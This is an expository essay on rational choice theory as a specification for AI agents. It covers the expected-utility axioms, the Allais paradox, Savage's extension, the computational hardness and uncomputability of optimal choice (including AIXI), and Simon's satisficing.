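# Rational Choice Theory as a Specification for AI Agents

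## What rational choice theory requires of an agent

Rational choice theory is a body of work in economics, statistics and philosophy that states which patterns of preference, belief and choice count as the consistent pursuit of a goal. It has roots in the work of Blaise Pascal and Daniel Bernoulli, and took its modern form between the 1920s and the 1950s through the philosopher Frank Ramsey, the mathematician John von Neumann, the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the statistician Leonard Savage. The theory centres on a short list of axioms, which are rules that an agent's preferences must obey. A representation theorem is a proof that an agent obeys the axioms exactly when it chooses as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by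 their probabilities.

Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the theory as a specification, which describes what a correct agent does but not how it does it. Some well-known arguments about the dangers of very capable AI also assume that such systems will meet this specification. Both uses depend on what the theory requires. It restricts goals less than people tend to suppose, since it allows almost any goal, but it demands much more of the agent's preferences. For every pair of gambles, however odd, the agent must either prefer one or be indifferent between them.

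### The four axioms

An agent ranks lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure outcome is a lottery with one entry. A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ∼ B. The lottery pA + (1−p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries.

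With that notation, the standard list is as follows.

- Completeness: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The comparisons line up in a single order.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some probability p, pA + (1−p)C ∼ B. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between.
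- Independence: for every C and every p above 0 and below 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

Completeness is probably the most disputed of the four requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of choosing between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. An agent could reasonably be undecided here without being indifferent. Adding a dollar to one side would settle the choice for an indifferent agent, but an undecided agent might stay undecided. Completeness rules out such preferential gaps. Many philosophers argue that rationality governs the judgments an agent holds but doesn't require the agent to have a judgment about everything. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring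 only that the agent could fill in its gaps without breaking the other rules. Economists who take "preference" to mean nothing more than choice get completeness automatically, because an agent that has to choose always chooses something.

The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with, a scheme known as a money pump. The philosopher John Broome argues more directly that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. Larry Temkin and others object that the feature that matters can change with the pair being compared. Someone choosing among three cars might compare the first and second on speed, the second and third on safety, and the first and third on looks, and it isn't obvious that the three verdicts have to be consistent with a single ranking.

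Continuity requires an agent to accept a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, for a modest gain. Many people say they would never accept a gamble between death and ten dollars, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the same people will cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The axiom is a problem for anyone who wants to build in an absolute prohibition, such as never killing an innocent person, because a rule that puts the prohibition ahead of everything else violates continuity. Such a rule also has strange implications under risk, since nearly every act carries some tiny chance of killing someone.

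Independence is the most important axiom. For example, suppose a coin decides your prize, and tails brings the same prize whichever option you pick. Then only the heads prizes should matter to your choice. Mongin (2019) notes in *The Allais paradox* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 appendix, which set out their axioms, had no explicit independence condition. HET Website's *The Early Debates* credits the axiom to Jacob Marschak in 1950 and, separately, to Paul Samuelson in 1952.

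The theory also treats a lottery over lotteries as identical to the simple lottery with the same final chances, an assumption often left implicit in the notation. For example, a coin flip for a ticket to a second coin flip for $100 is treated as a one-in-four chance of $100. Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, points out that this excludes any taste for gambling itself, although there seems to be nothing irrational about enjoying the second flip.

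### The theorem and a worked example

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. These preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery with outcomes x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, … is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + ….

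Suppose an agent prefers more money to less and faces lotteries over $0, $50 and $100. We can set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, because these two values are arbitrary as long as $100 gets the higher one. Continuity guarantees that some chance of $100, with $0 otherwise, is exactly as good to the agent as $50 for sure. If that chance is 0.7, then u($50) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. These three utilities determine the agent's preferences among all lotteries over the three amounts. For example, a 0.9 chance of $50, with $0 otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, while a 0.6 chance of $100, with $0 otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, so the agent must prefer the chance at $50.

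An agent that is indifferent between $50 and a 0.7 chance of $100 must prefer a 0.9 chance of $50 to a 0.60 chance of $100, and this follows from the axioms without any reference to utility. By independence, the agent can replace the $50 in the first lottery with a 0.7 chance of $100, which makes that lottery equivalent to a 0.63 chance of $100. Independence also implies that a 0.63 chance of $100 is better than a 0.60 chance, so by transitivity the agent prefers the 0.9 chance of $50. The general proof uses the same steps. By continuity, every outcome is equivalent to some mixture of the best and worst outcomes. Independence lets those mixtures replace the outcomes in any lottery, and multiplying out the probabilities reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome. An outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome in its equivalent mixture.

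The agent has chosen an option averaging $45 over one averaging $60. The theory allows this because the value 0.7 already reflects the agent's caution about risk. A less cautious agent, indifferent between $50 and a 0.5 chance of $100, would have u($50) = 0.5. Its expected utilities would be 0.45 and 0.60, so it would have to choose the other option. Both agents are coherent, meaning they obey all four axioms.

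The theorem determines u except for its scale and zero point. If u represents the preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Hausman compares this to Fahrenheit and Centigrade. Changing the scale or zero point preserves comparisons between differences in utility, so for the first agent the step from $0 to $50 always adds more utility than the step from $50 to $100 (0.7 against 0.3 on the scale used here). It doesn't preserve ratios of utilities, since adding 1 to every utility turns 0.7 and 1 into 1.7 and 2. Nor can anyone use the numbers to compare two agents, because two people with identical preferences over every lottery might still differ in how much they care about the outcomes.

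The theorem leaves the agent's goals almost entirely open. An agent that preferred $0 to $50 and $50 to $100 could satisfy all four axioms. In Hausman's example, a man would rather have mouse droppings than carrots as a side dish, which is irrational under the theory only if he also prefers to be healthy. Some philosophers think this is too permissive. Derek Parfit imagined a person who is indifferent to anything that happens on a future Tuesday. Such a person seems irrational even if this indifference is consistent with their other preferences.

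The axioms can't be used to test an agent until someone fixes the list of outcomes, because with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, any pattern of choice satisfies them. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. This violates transitivity. But if "x when the alternative was y" and "x when the alternative was z" count as different outcomes, his preferences no longer form a cycle. Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only where it would be rational to have a preference between them. That requires a judgment about what is reasonable to care about, which the axioms can't provide.

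### Allais's lotteries

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who put two questions to participants at a 1952 conference on risk in Paris. Both can be presented as a draw of one ticket from a hundred, with prizes in millions of francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
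| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The first choice is between A and B. A pays 100 million whichever ticket comes up, while B pays 500 million on ten of the tickets, 100 million on 89 of them and nothing on the one that is left. The second choice is between C, which pays 100 million on eleven tickets, and D, which pays 500 million on ten. Many people choose A and D. They won't risk losing a certain 100 million, but when they will probably get nothing either way, they choose the larger prize.

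No utility function fits that pair of choices. Preferring A to B means that

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0). Preferring D to C means that

0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) leaves the same inequality pointing the other way. The table shows why. On tickets 12 to 100, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. By independence, the shared column shouldn't matter.

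Savage, one of the theory's chief defenders, gave answers that violated it himself, according to the economist Bertrand Munier, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022). Estimates of how common such answers are vary. Munier puts the share in Allais's later survey at about 65%, while Mongin, working from the results Allais published in 1979, gives 46%. Experiments in the 1960s and 1970s found violations in 27% to 61% of subjects, with the highest figure coming from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who chose their amounts carefully. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko later reviewed 81 experiments and called the effect fragile. It tends to appear when the stakes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and to reverse when the risky lotteries split their probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes.

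Whether the people who choose A and D are making a mistake is a separate question, and Mongin argues that it was the one Allais cared about, because he was writing about the "rational man", not the "real man". Some later experiments tried to answer it by having subjects reflect. Paul Slovic and Tversky let people choose, showed them prepared arguments, and let them choose again, and violations persisted in the second round. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked subjects to score general rules of conduct, and on average subjects scored a rule of preferring certainty higher than rules in the spirit of expected utility. This result is suggestive at most, since there were nineteen subjects and they gave nearly every rule a high score.

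Savage kept the axiom and decided that his own first answers had been wrong. Others keep the answers and redescribe the outcome. They argue that winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune comes with regret, so it isn't the same outcome as winning nothing in D. This works, but it reopens the redescription loophole. A third group changes the theory. Lara Buchak weakens independence and lets agents give the risk of a bad result more weight than its probability alone would warrant. Strictly speaking, the choices alone don't show that people violate independence. Applying the axiom to the stated lotteries also requires assuming that people treat compound lotteries and simple ones alike, and as Mongin notes, the experiments can't show which assumption failed.

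### Savage's extension: probabilities from choices

So far each lottery has come with its probabilities, but outside casinos this is rare. A mountaineer deciding whether to go for the summit has weather records, but must judge for herself how far they apply to that day. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage showed how to derive probabilities from the agent's preferences instead of taking them as given.

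He starts with a set of states of the world, such as rain and no rain, and a set of outcomes. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, yields a wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't. The agent ranks acts. If it would rather stake a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, it evidently thinks heads more likely. If we also know the agent's utilities, we can calculate the probability it assigns to an event. The first agent in the worked example has u($50) = 0.7. If it is indifferent between $50 for sure and a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, then its probability of rain is 0.7.

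Several axioms have to hold for such inferences to work. The ranking of acts must be complete and transitive. The size of the prize must not affect which event the agent prefers to bet on. The state of the world must not affect how good an outcome is. If the agent enjoyed money less on wet days, its bets would reflect that as well as how likely it thought rain was. Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. Let E be an event, and consider four acts.

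| Act | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

Suppose acts f and g yield X and Y respectively if event E occurs, and both yield Z if it doesn't. Acts f′ and g′ are the same except that they yield W instead of Z. If the agent weakly prefers f to g, it must weakly prefer f′ to g′, because each pair differs only in whether it yields X or Y when E occurs. Allais's choices break this rule too, where E is the drawing of one of tickets 1 to 11, Z is 100 million and W is nothing.

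Savage proved that an agent who satisfies all his axioms behaves as an expected utility maximiser, with a unique probability function over states and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, distinguish two things Savage wanted from this result. It sets a minimal standard of rationality, and it helps researchers model choices, because preferences that obey the axioms determine both the agent's beliefs and values.

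The result requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including impossible ones, such as an act that produces "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day. The sure-thing principle is also plausible only when the agent's acts don't change the chances of the states. If a smoker divides the future by how long she will live, the chances of those states depend on whether she quits, and following the principle can lead her to choose badly. Jeffrey's theory of 1965 avoids this problem by weighting each outcome by its probability given the act, and it doesn't need the sure-thing principle. But under Jeffrey's theory, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two events is more likely.

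### Specification, description and prediction

Stefánsson writes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use expected utility theory "to explain, predict, and prescribe choices under risk". These uses easily blur together in economics. Hausman remarks that chemists don't advise molecules, whereas many of an economist's claims about how people choose are also claims about how they ought to choose. With AI systems, it is useful to keep the three uses separate because different evidence bears on each.

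As a specification, the theory defines which choices are correct, given an agent's goals and beliefs. People or machines that choose incorrectly don't refute the theory, just as mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic. A case where breaking one of its rules is sensible would count against it, and Allais thought he had found one.

As a description, rational choice theory is a claim about how an actual agent chooses. The Allais experiments are direct evidence about people, and they mostly count against the theory. A system could also fit the description in one setting but not another, or fit it only roughly, so a plain yes or no is seldom an adequate answer.

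When used for prediction, rational choice theory is applied to choices nobody has observed yet, including those of systems nobody has built. The other two uses can't justify such predictions, because the correctness of a rule doesn't show that a future system will follow it, and violations by current systems don't show that it won't. A prediction requires some further reason to expect that the pressures on a system, from its training or from competition with others, will push its choices towards the axioms. It also requires some idea of the system's goals, because an agent known only to maximise expected utility might do nearly anything.

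### Acting as if

Both theorems concern only what an agent chooses, not how it works internally. Suppose one program stores the numbers 0, 0.7 and 1, multiplies them by probabilities and compares the results. Another has only a table listing which lottery to take from each pair it will ever meet. If their choices agree, the theorems apply equally to both programs. Both act as if they maximised expected utility, though only the first contains a utility function. Conversely, a program with a utility function written into its code may search so poorly that no utility function fits its choices.

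On this reading, utility summarizes preferences and can't be the reason for them. Hausman argues that a person who takes the banana over the apple does so because she prefers it, and that saying the banana has "more utility" only restates that preference. So although economists can test whether some utility function fits a finite record of choices, a fit doesn't show that anything inside the agent computes the function or tries to increase its value.

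Bossaerts and colleagues argue that the "as if" reading does not answer worries about computation. Defenders of the theory sometimes claim it does, since nobody supposes that the agent really does the calculations. But an agent whose choices always match a maximiser's has somehow solved the maximiser's problem, so if that problem is too hard to solve, no agent behaves that way. Bossaerts and colleagues add that if an agent's beliefs are purely "as if", an outsider has no ground for calling the agent misguided, which weakens the theory as a standard.

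Inferring preferences from behaviour is also difficult, because choices are evidence of what an agent wants only when combined with an assumption about what it believes its options to be. Hausman's example is Romeo, who takes poison in the tomb although he could still elope with Juliet. An observer who equated preference with choice would conclude that Romeo would rather die than elope, but he doesn't know she is alive. Assumptions about an AI system's beliefs can be hard to check.

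### How a language model comes to make a choice

Most of the AI systems whose choices researchers now study are language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then draws one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. A model asked to answer "A" or "B" might give "A" a probability of 0.8 and "B" 0.2, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature changes these odds. At temperature 1 they stay at four to one, at 0.5 they become sixteen to one, and at 2 they fall to two to one. At zero the software always takes the most likely token. The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the network to predict a large amount of text, much of it by people who disagree with one another.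 Further training shifts the network towards answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly, which also shifts the choices it tends to make. Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. The final choice then depends on which steps the model happened to write, and it may choose differently with the mode on than with it off. This process doesn't require a stored table of utilities, and an experimenter has to decide whether the model's "preference" is its most likely answer, the share of runs in which it gives that answer, or the answer it reaches after reasoning.

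## Why the rules can be stated exactly but not carried out exactly

Perfect play in chess takes a few lines to define. A procedure called backward induction labels every finished game a win, a draw or a loss for White, then works backwards to the opening position. A position where White is to move gets the best label for White among the positions one move ahead, and a position where Black is to move gets the worst. A perfect player always moves to a position with the best label for their side. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) lists chess among the problems that become trivial given infinite computing power.

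Finite computing power makes it infeasible to run backward induction on the whole game of chess. A typical position offers around 30 legal moves, so games of 40 moves a side can unfold in about 30^80, or 10^118, ways. A computer checking a billion billion games every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36. Many games pass through the same positions, which saves a lot of work, but there are still more than 10^40 distinct positions. Chess programs therefore search a small part of the tree and estimate the rest, which is enough to beat every human player. The exact definition of the best move still matters because it specifies what the programs are approximating. Programmers have run backward induction in full for endings with seven pieces or fewer, so anyone can look up exactly where a strong player went wrong in one.

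The axioms of rational choice, together with an agent's utilities and beliefs, determine which option is right, but they don't provide a practical way to find it. Some decisions are hard only because there are many options to compare. For others, every known method takes an impractical amount of time, and for a few, no program could find the answer.

### Long menus

Completeness requires the agent to compare every pair of options. If a shopper can take or leave each of ten goods, she has 2^10 = 1,024 possible bundles, and so 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs to compare. (Bossaerts and colleagues put the number of comparisons at up to 102,247,563, but their formula counts the possible rankings of ten items, with ties allowed.) Transitivity lets her infer most of these pairwise preferences from the rest. A standard sorting method ranks all 1,024 bundles with at most 9,217 comparisons, and finding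 just the favourite takes 1,023.

A computer can handle that easily, but every extra good doubles the number of bundles. Twenty goods give about a million bundles and 550 billion pairs. A typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 products, so the number of possible bundles has over 12,000 digits.

Still, a huge number of options doesn't by itself make a choice hard. If the value of a bundle is just the sum of the values of the goods in it, and the shopper has no budget limit, she can consider each product separately, and 40,000 easy decisions will give her the best of 2^40,000 bundles. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021) stress in *The complexity of the consumer problem* that an exponential number of options only shows that checking them one by one is slow. The same is true of updating beliefs. In an example from Bossaerts and colleagues, an investor watches ten securities,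 each of which gives a good or bad signal in each of 30 rounds. There are 2^300 possible histories, yet updating her beliefs is easy because she can handle each security separately.

### Buying things that can't be divided

An argument that a choice is hard must cover every possible shortcut. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some program always solves it in at most k·n^c steps, where n is the length of the problem's description and k and c are constants. The class P contains the tractable yes-or-no problems. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, whether or not it can quickly find one. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Researchers have looked for a fast method for NP-hard problems for decades without finding one.

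Given items with weights and values, the knapsack problem is to find the most valuable set that fits in a bag of limited capacity. This problem is NP-hard, and it can be turned into a shopping problem. Each item becomes a good, its weight becomes the price, and the bag's capacity becomes the budget. The utility of a bundle is the sum of its items' values, with nothing extra for a second copy. The best affordable bundle is then the best way to pack the bag, so a fast method for shopping would give a fast method for packing, and therefore for every problem in NP. This argument, called a reduction, proves that shopping for indivisible goods is NP-hard too.

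Here is a small case from Bossaerts and colleagues, retold as shopping with a budget of 265.

| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Price | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

The best bundle is goods 2, 5 and 8, which use the shopper's whole budget of 265 and have a total value of 375. It leaves out good 1, which offers the most value for money. The obvious approach is to buy in order of value for money, which is the order of the table, but this gives a total value of only 322. The shopper spends 223 on goods 1 to 5 and can't buy anything else, because she has 42 left and the cheapest remaining good costs 43.

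People struggle with such cases too. In an experiment by Murawski and Bossaerts, about 77% of participants solved the versions where buying items in order of value for money works. Only about 7% solved the versions where they had to choose four items correctly before that method would correctly fill in the rest.

The knapsack reduction, though, only shows that the problem is hard when prices have many digits. If prices are small whole numbers, a program can build a table of the best value achievable with each budget up to 265, which takes about ten times 265 steps. The proof by Gilboa and colleagues avoids this limitation because every item in it costs 1. They start from set cover, another NP-hard problem. For example, a shopper might want to be able to phone, text, email, play music, browse the internet and store photos. Each device does some of these things, and she has to work out whether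 the t devices she can afford could meet every need. Her utility is the product of six counts, one for each need, of the purchased devices that meet it. The product is zero if any need goes unmet and at least 1 otherwise. This utility function is continuous, never falls when she buys more, and has the shape that economics textbooks assume, so the difficulty doesn't come from strange tastes.

Checking a suggestion is much easier than finding one. Gilboa and colleagues describe John, who spends a little over $3 every morning on coffee and a newspaper, and believes he can't afford a car at $99 a month. His friend Mary points out that he could pay for it by giving up the coffee and the paper, and he buys the car. John already knew what everything cost and what he liked. A utility maximiser would never change its behaviour because someone mentioned an option it already had.

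The problem extends to beliefs. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if good 8 belongs to the best bundle in the table above. The listed prices and values imply that it does, so the only fair price the laws of probability allow is $1. These laws require an agent to be certain of everything its information logically implies, which philosophers call logical omniscience. A shopper who hasn't worked out the best bundle will reasonably offer less. Bossaerts and colleagues simulated an agent that tried random bundles and adjusted its beliefs after each one. After 30 tries, its beliefs still didn't show which goods were in the best bundle.

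### Planning with partial information

Many decisions come in sequences, and how hard it is to find the best actions then depends heavily on what the agent can see. If a robot always knows which of a listed set of states it is in, and how likely each action is to lead to each other state, backward induction is fast because it needs only one entry for each state at each time step.

Now suppose the robot gets only imperfect signals about its state. Its best action can depend on the whole history of signals. With two possible signals and 20 moves, the robot might have to act after any of 1,048,575 histories, and with two actions available each time, it has 2^1,048,575 possible plans. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning of this kind over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the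 hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Since PSPACE includes all of NP, a fast method for this kind of planning is even less likely than one for the knapsack problem.

If the robot has no limit on its number of moves, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether some plan beats a given target, even with unlimited time. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in work that Leike and Hutter cite.

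Settling for a nearly optimal plan can limit how far ahead the robot has to look. If it gives each step 1% less weight than the one before, everything after the first 459 steps carries less than 1% of the total weight, so it can ignore those later steps. Leike and Hutter use a cut-off like this to prove that near-optimal plans are computable for an agent that knows the probabilities governing its environment. But a computable plan can still take far too much computation to find. With two possible actions and two possible signals at each step, the tree for 459 steps has 4^459 branches, a number with 277 digits.

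### Choosing from an infinite menu

Even a one-off choice can be impossible to compute if the menu is infinite. *Recursive Rational Choice* (Lewis 1981, a technical report that preceded a 1985 journal article) studies choice functions, which take a menu and return its best options. The options form a continuum, like quantities of divisible goods, and Lewis approximated them with numbers that a program can calculate. For every menu he allowed, some program can tell whether a given option is on it, and a program can also calculate each option's utility. Even so, Lewis proved that, trivial cases aside, no program can correctly decide which choices go with which menus. In his terms, a nontrivial rational choice function can be represented but not realised on a machine.

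Here is a simpler example than Lewis's. Each computer program defines a menu that contains a dull prize and, if the program stops after exactly n steps, a good prize numbered n. Running the program for 500 steps shows whether good prize 500 is on the menu. The dull prize has utility 0, and any good prize has utility 1. But the dull prize is the best option only if the program never stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether programs stop. In *Relatively Recursive Rational Choice*, Lewis (1981) showed that even a machine with a hypothetical device for answering Turing's question couldn't carry out the choice functions he studied.

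These problems don't arise with a finite menu, because an agent can compare everything on it. An agent can also handle an endless stream of options if it stops looking at some point. *Decisions over Sequences* (Bhardwaj and Chatterjee, 2026) studies rules for choosing from such streams when each item comes from a finite list of alternatives. It proves that if a rule always reaches a decision after finitely many items, whatever the stream, then some fixed number of items is always enough. A simple machine with a fixed amount of memory can carry out any such rule. The rule "take x if it ever turns up, and otherwise take the first item" doesn't qualify, because an agent still waiting for x can never be sure it won't come. So an agent can always have a workable rule, but it may miss good options that arrive late.

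### AIXI

The most ambitious attempt to specify a rational agent completely is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Savage's theory lets an agent start with almost any probabilities. AIXI's definition fills in the starting probabilities as well, using the lengths of computer programs. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line:

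aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The agent runs for m cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program q is a hypothesis about how the world works. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and it turns q and the agent's actions into a series of observations and rewards. A program of length ℓ(q) bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so simpler hypotheses count for more, and the formula excludes programs that contradict what the agent has already seen. The square brackets hold the total future reward. The alternating maxima and sums are backward induction again, as in chess, except that the agent takes a weighted average over what the world might do instead of assuming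 an opponent's best reply.

For example, suppose one cycle remains and only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, which normalize to probabilities of 80% and 20%. Going left gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct, going right gives a reward of 5 if the longer one is correct, and the reward is otherwise 0. The expected rewards are 0.8 for left and 1 for right, so AIXI goes right. In the actual definition, infinitely many programs fit any history.

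This definition still leaves the choice of U open, and the length of a program depends on that choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews results showing that a badly chosen set of starting weights can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, although Hutter had earlier described AIXI as essentially unique. The goal can also be changed. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a general utility function over histories, which brings AIXI closer to the agents of rational choice theory.

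Leike and Hutter proved that no program can compute AIXI, whichever U one picks. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's actions. Then someone could write an environment that runs this program to predict each action. The environment gives no reward while the agent acts as predicted, and full reward in every cycle after the agent first deviates. Since this environment is itself a program, it has some positive weight w in AIXI's calculations. As AIXI follows its policy and receives no reward, its expected reward eventually falls below w (on a scale where 1 means full reward from then on). But deviating would have an expected value of at least w, because the environment is consistent with everything observed so far and would then give full reward. So deviating is better, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's optimal actions.

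Some uncomputable quantities can be approximated by a program that prints a series of guesses and eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter call such quantities limit computable, and argue that an ideal agent that is not even limit computable is useless as a guide to practical research. They showed that AIXI, as first defined for an infinite future, is not limit computable for at least some choices of U.

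Leike and Hutter traced this to two causes. First, AIXI has to detect exact ties between actions, and increasingly accurate estimates of two values may never show whether they are equal. Second, the original definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world goes on forever without further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second action. They changed the definition to count all rewards, and let the agent accept any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable, though for some choices of U it still isn't computable.

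A version that a computer could run must be restricted further. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) defined AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l that run for at most time t. Its computing time is of the order of t·2^l. For programs of 1,000 bits, about as long as a line and a half of text, 2^l is roughly 10^301. Cruder approximations do run, and by 2012 one had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. But as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power to make steady gains in intelligence as AIXI's theory measures it.

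### Can an agent act as if it had solved the problem?

The knapsack reduction makes Bossaerts and colleagues' reply to the "as if" defence concrete. The reduction depends only on which bundle the shopper ends up with for each list of prices and values, not on how she thinks. If intuition, habit or a neural network always picked the right bundle quickly, it would be a fast method for solving an NP-hard problem.

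The best response to this reply is probably that the agent did the work in advance. Evolution or training might have filled in a table of answers, which the agent can look up quickly. This could work for a small, fixed set of problems, but with 50 goods and ten possible prices for each, the table would need 10^50 entries. Gilboa and colleagues discuss a related defence, that each consumer has only one utility function to maximise, and it might be an easy one. For example, a consumer who cares only about how much of the first good she gets can choose easily. They answer that a utility function encodes what each product does for the consumer, so every new product changes the function and gives her a new problem.

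A weaker claim is that agents get close to the optimum, which is realistic for some problems. Fast methods for the knapsack problem can guarantee a result within 1% of the best, or within any other fixed margin. Set cover is much harder to approximate. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2015) note in *Consumer Choice as Constrained Imitation* that with r needs to cover, the lowest cost can be approximated only to within a factor of about 1 + log r. A shopper with 100 needs could therefore pay up to 5.6 times the lowest possible price.

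An agent that is close to optimal can still be incoherent. For example, an agent that loses at most 1% on every choice can have circular preferences among options that are nearly equal in value. Modibo Camara's theorems concern which preferences an agent can satisfy exactly in a reasonable time, while the standard in bounded optimality is the best program that a given machine can run.

### Worst cases and unproved assumptions

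NP-hardness describes worst cases, so most of the problems an agent meets may still be easy. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a graduate student living on $25,000 a year, who has so little left after rent and food that she can plausibly consider all her real options, but no longer can once she becomes a professor. For several standard problems, researchers have found that the hardest cases fall within a narrow range. But Bossaerts and colleagues report that many of the real-world cases studied so far were hard. A hardness theorem alone therefore can't show that a particular AI system chooses badly in its everyday work.

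NP-hard problems are intractable only if P differs from NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The limit on approximating set cover rests on the same assumption, so the difficulty of finding a near-optimal choice is also unproved.

If P equals NP, the knapsack problem would be tractable in the formal sense, though the algorithm might still be too slow to use. Planning with partial information could remain intractable even then. The uncomputability results hold whether or not P equals NP, and no faster computer or better algorithm can overturn them. But they depend on infinity, in the form of endless menus, unlimited time or a world that could be any program. A real machine with finite memory and a deadline never faces those problems in full, and it usually runs out of time or memory long before computability becomes the obstacle.

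## What a limited agent should do instead

An agent that can't find the best option could look for one that is good enough, as Herbert Simon suggested in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). One of his examples is a person selling a house, who gets offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller sets an aspiration level, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. The seller doesn't have to rank every possible price or assign each a probability. Simon later named this approach satisficing.

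Simon also tried the idea on chess. From a middle-game position, eight more moves by each side allow about 10^24 continuations. Simon looked only for continuations that led to clearly won positions, then checked the opponent's replies. This left fewer than 100 continuations to examine in each of two positions.

One objection to satisficing is that it treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally good, although any seller would prefer the second. Simon replied that the two offers may never be available at the same time. That is fair, but the seller still has to choose an aspiration level. If offers are spread evenly between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for another one costs $200, the seller should hold out for $18,000. The next offer has a one in five chance of exceeding that, and would exceed it by $1,000 on average, so the expected gain from waiting equals the $200 cost. But to work this out,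 the seller has to estimate probabilities and maximise, which takes the kind of effort that satisficing was meant to save.

### Counting the cost of thought

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed counting the time and effort of deliberation against the expected utility of a decision. He called this "type II" rationality, to distinguish it from ordinary expected utility maximisation. A chess player who is rational in this sense stops thinking when the likely improvement in the move is no longer worth the time on the clock.

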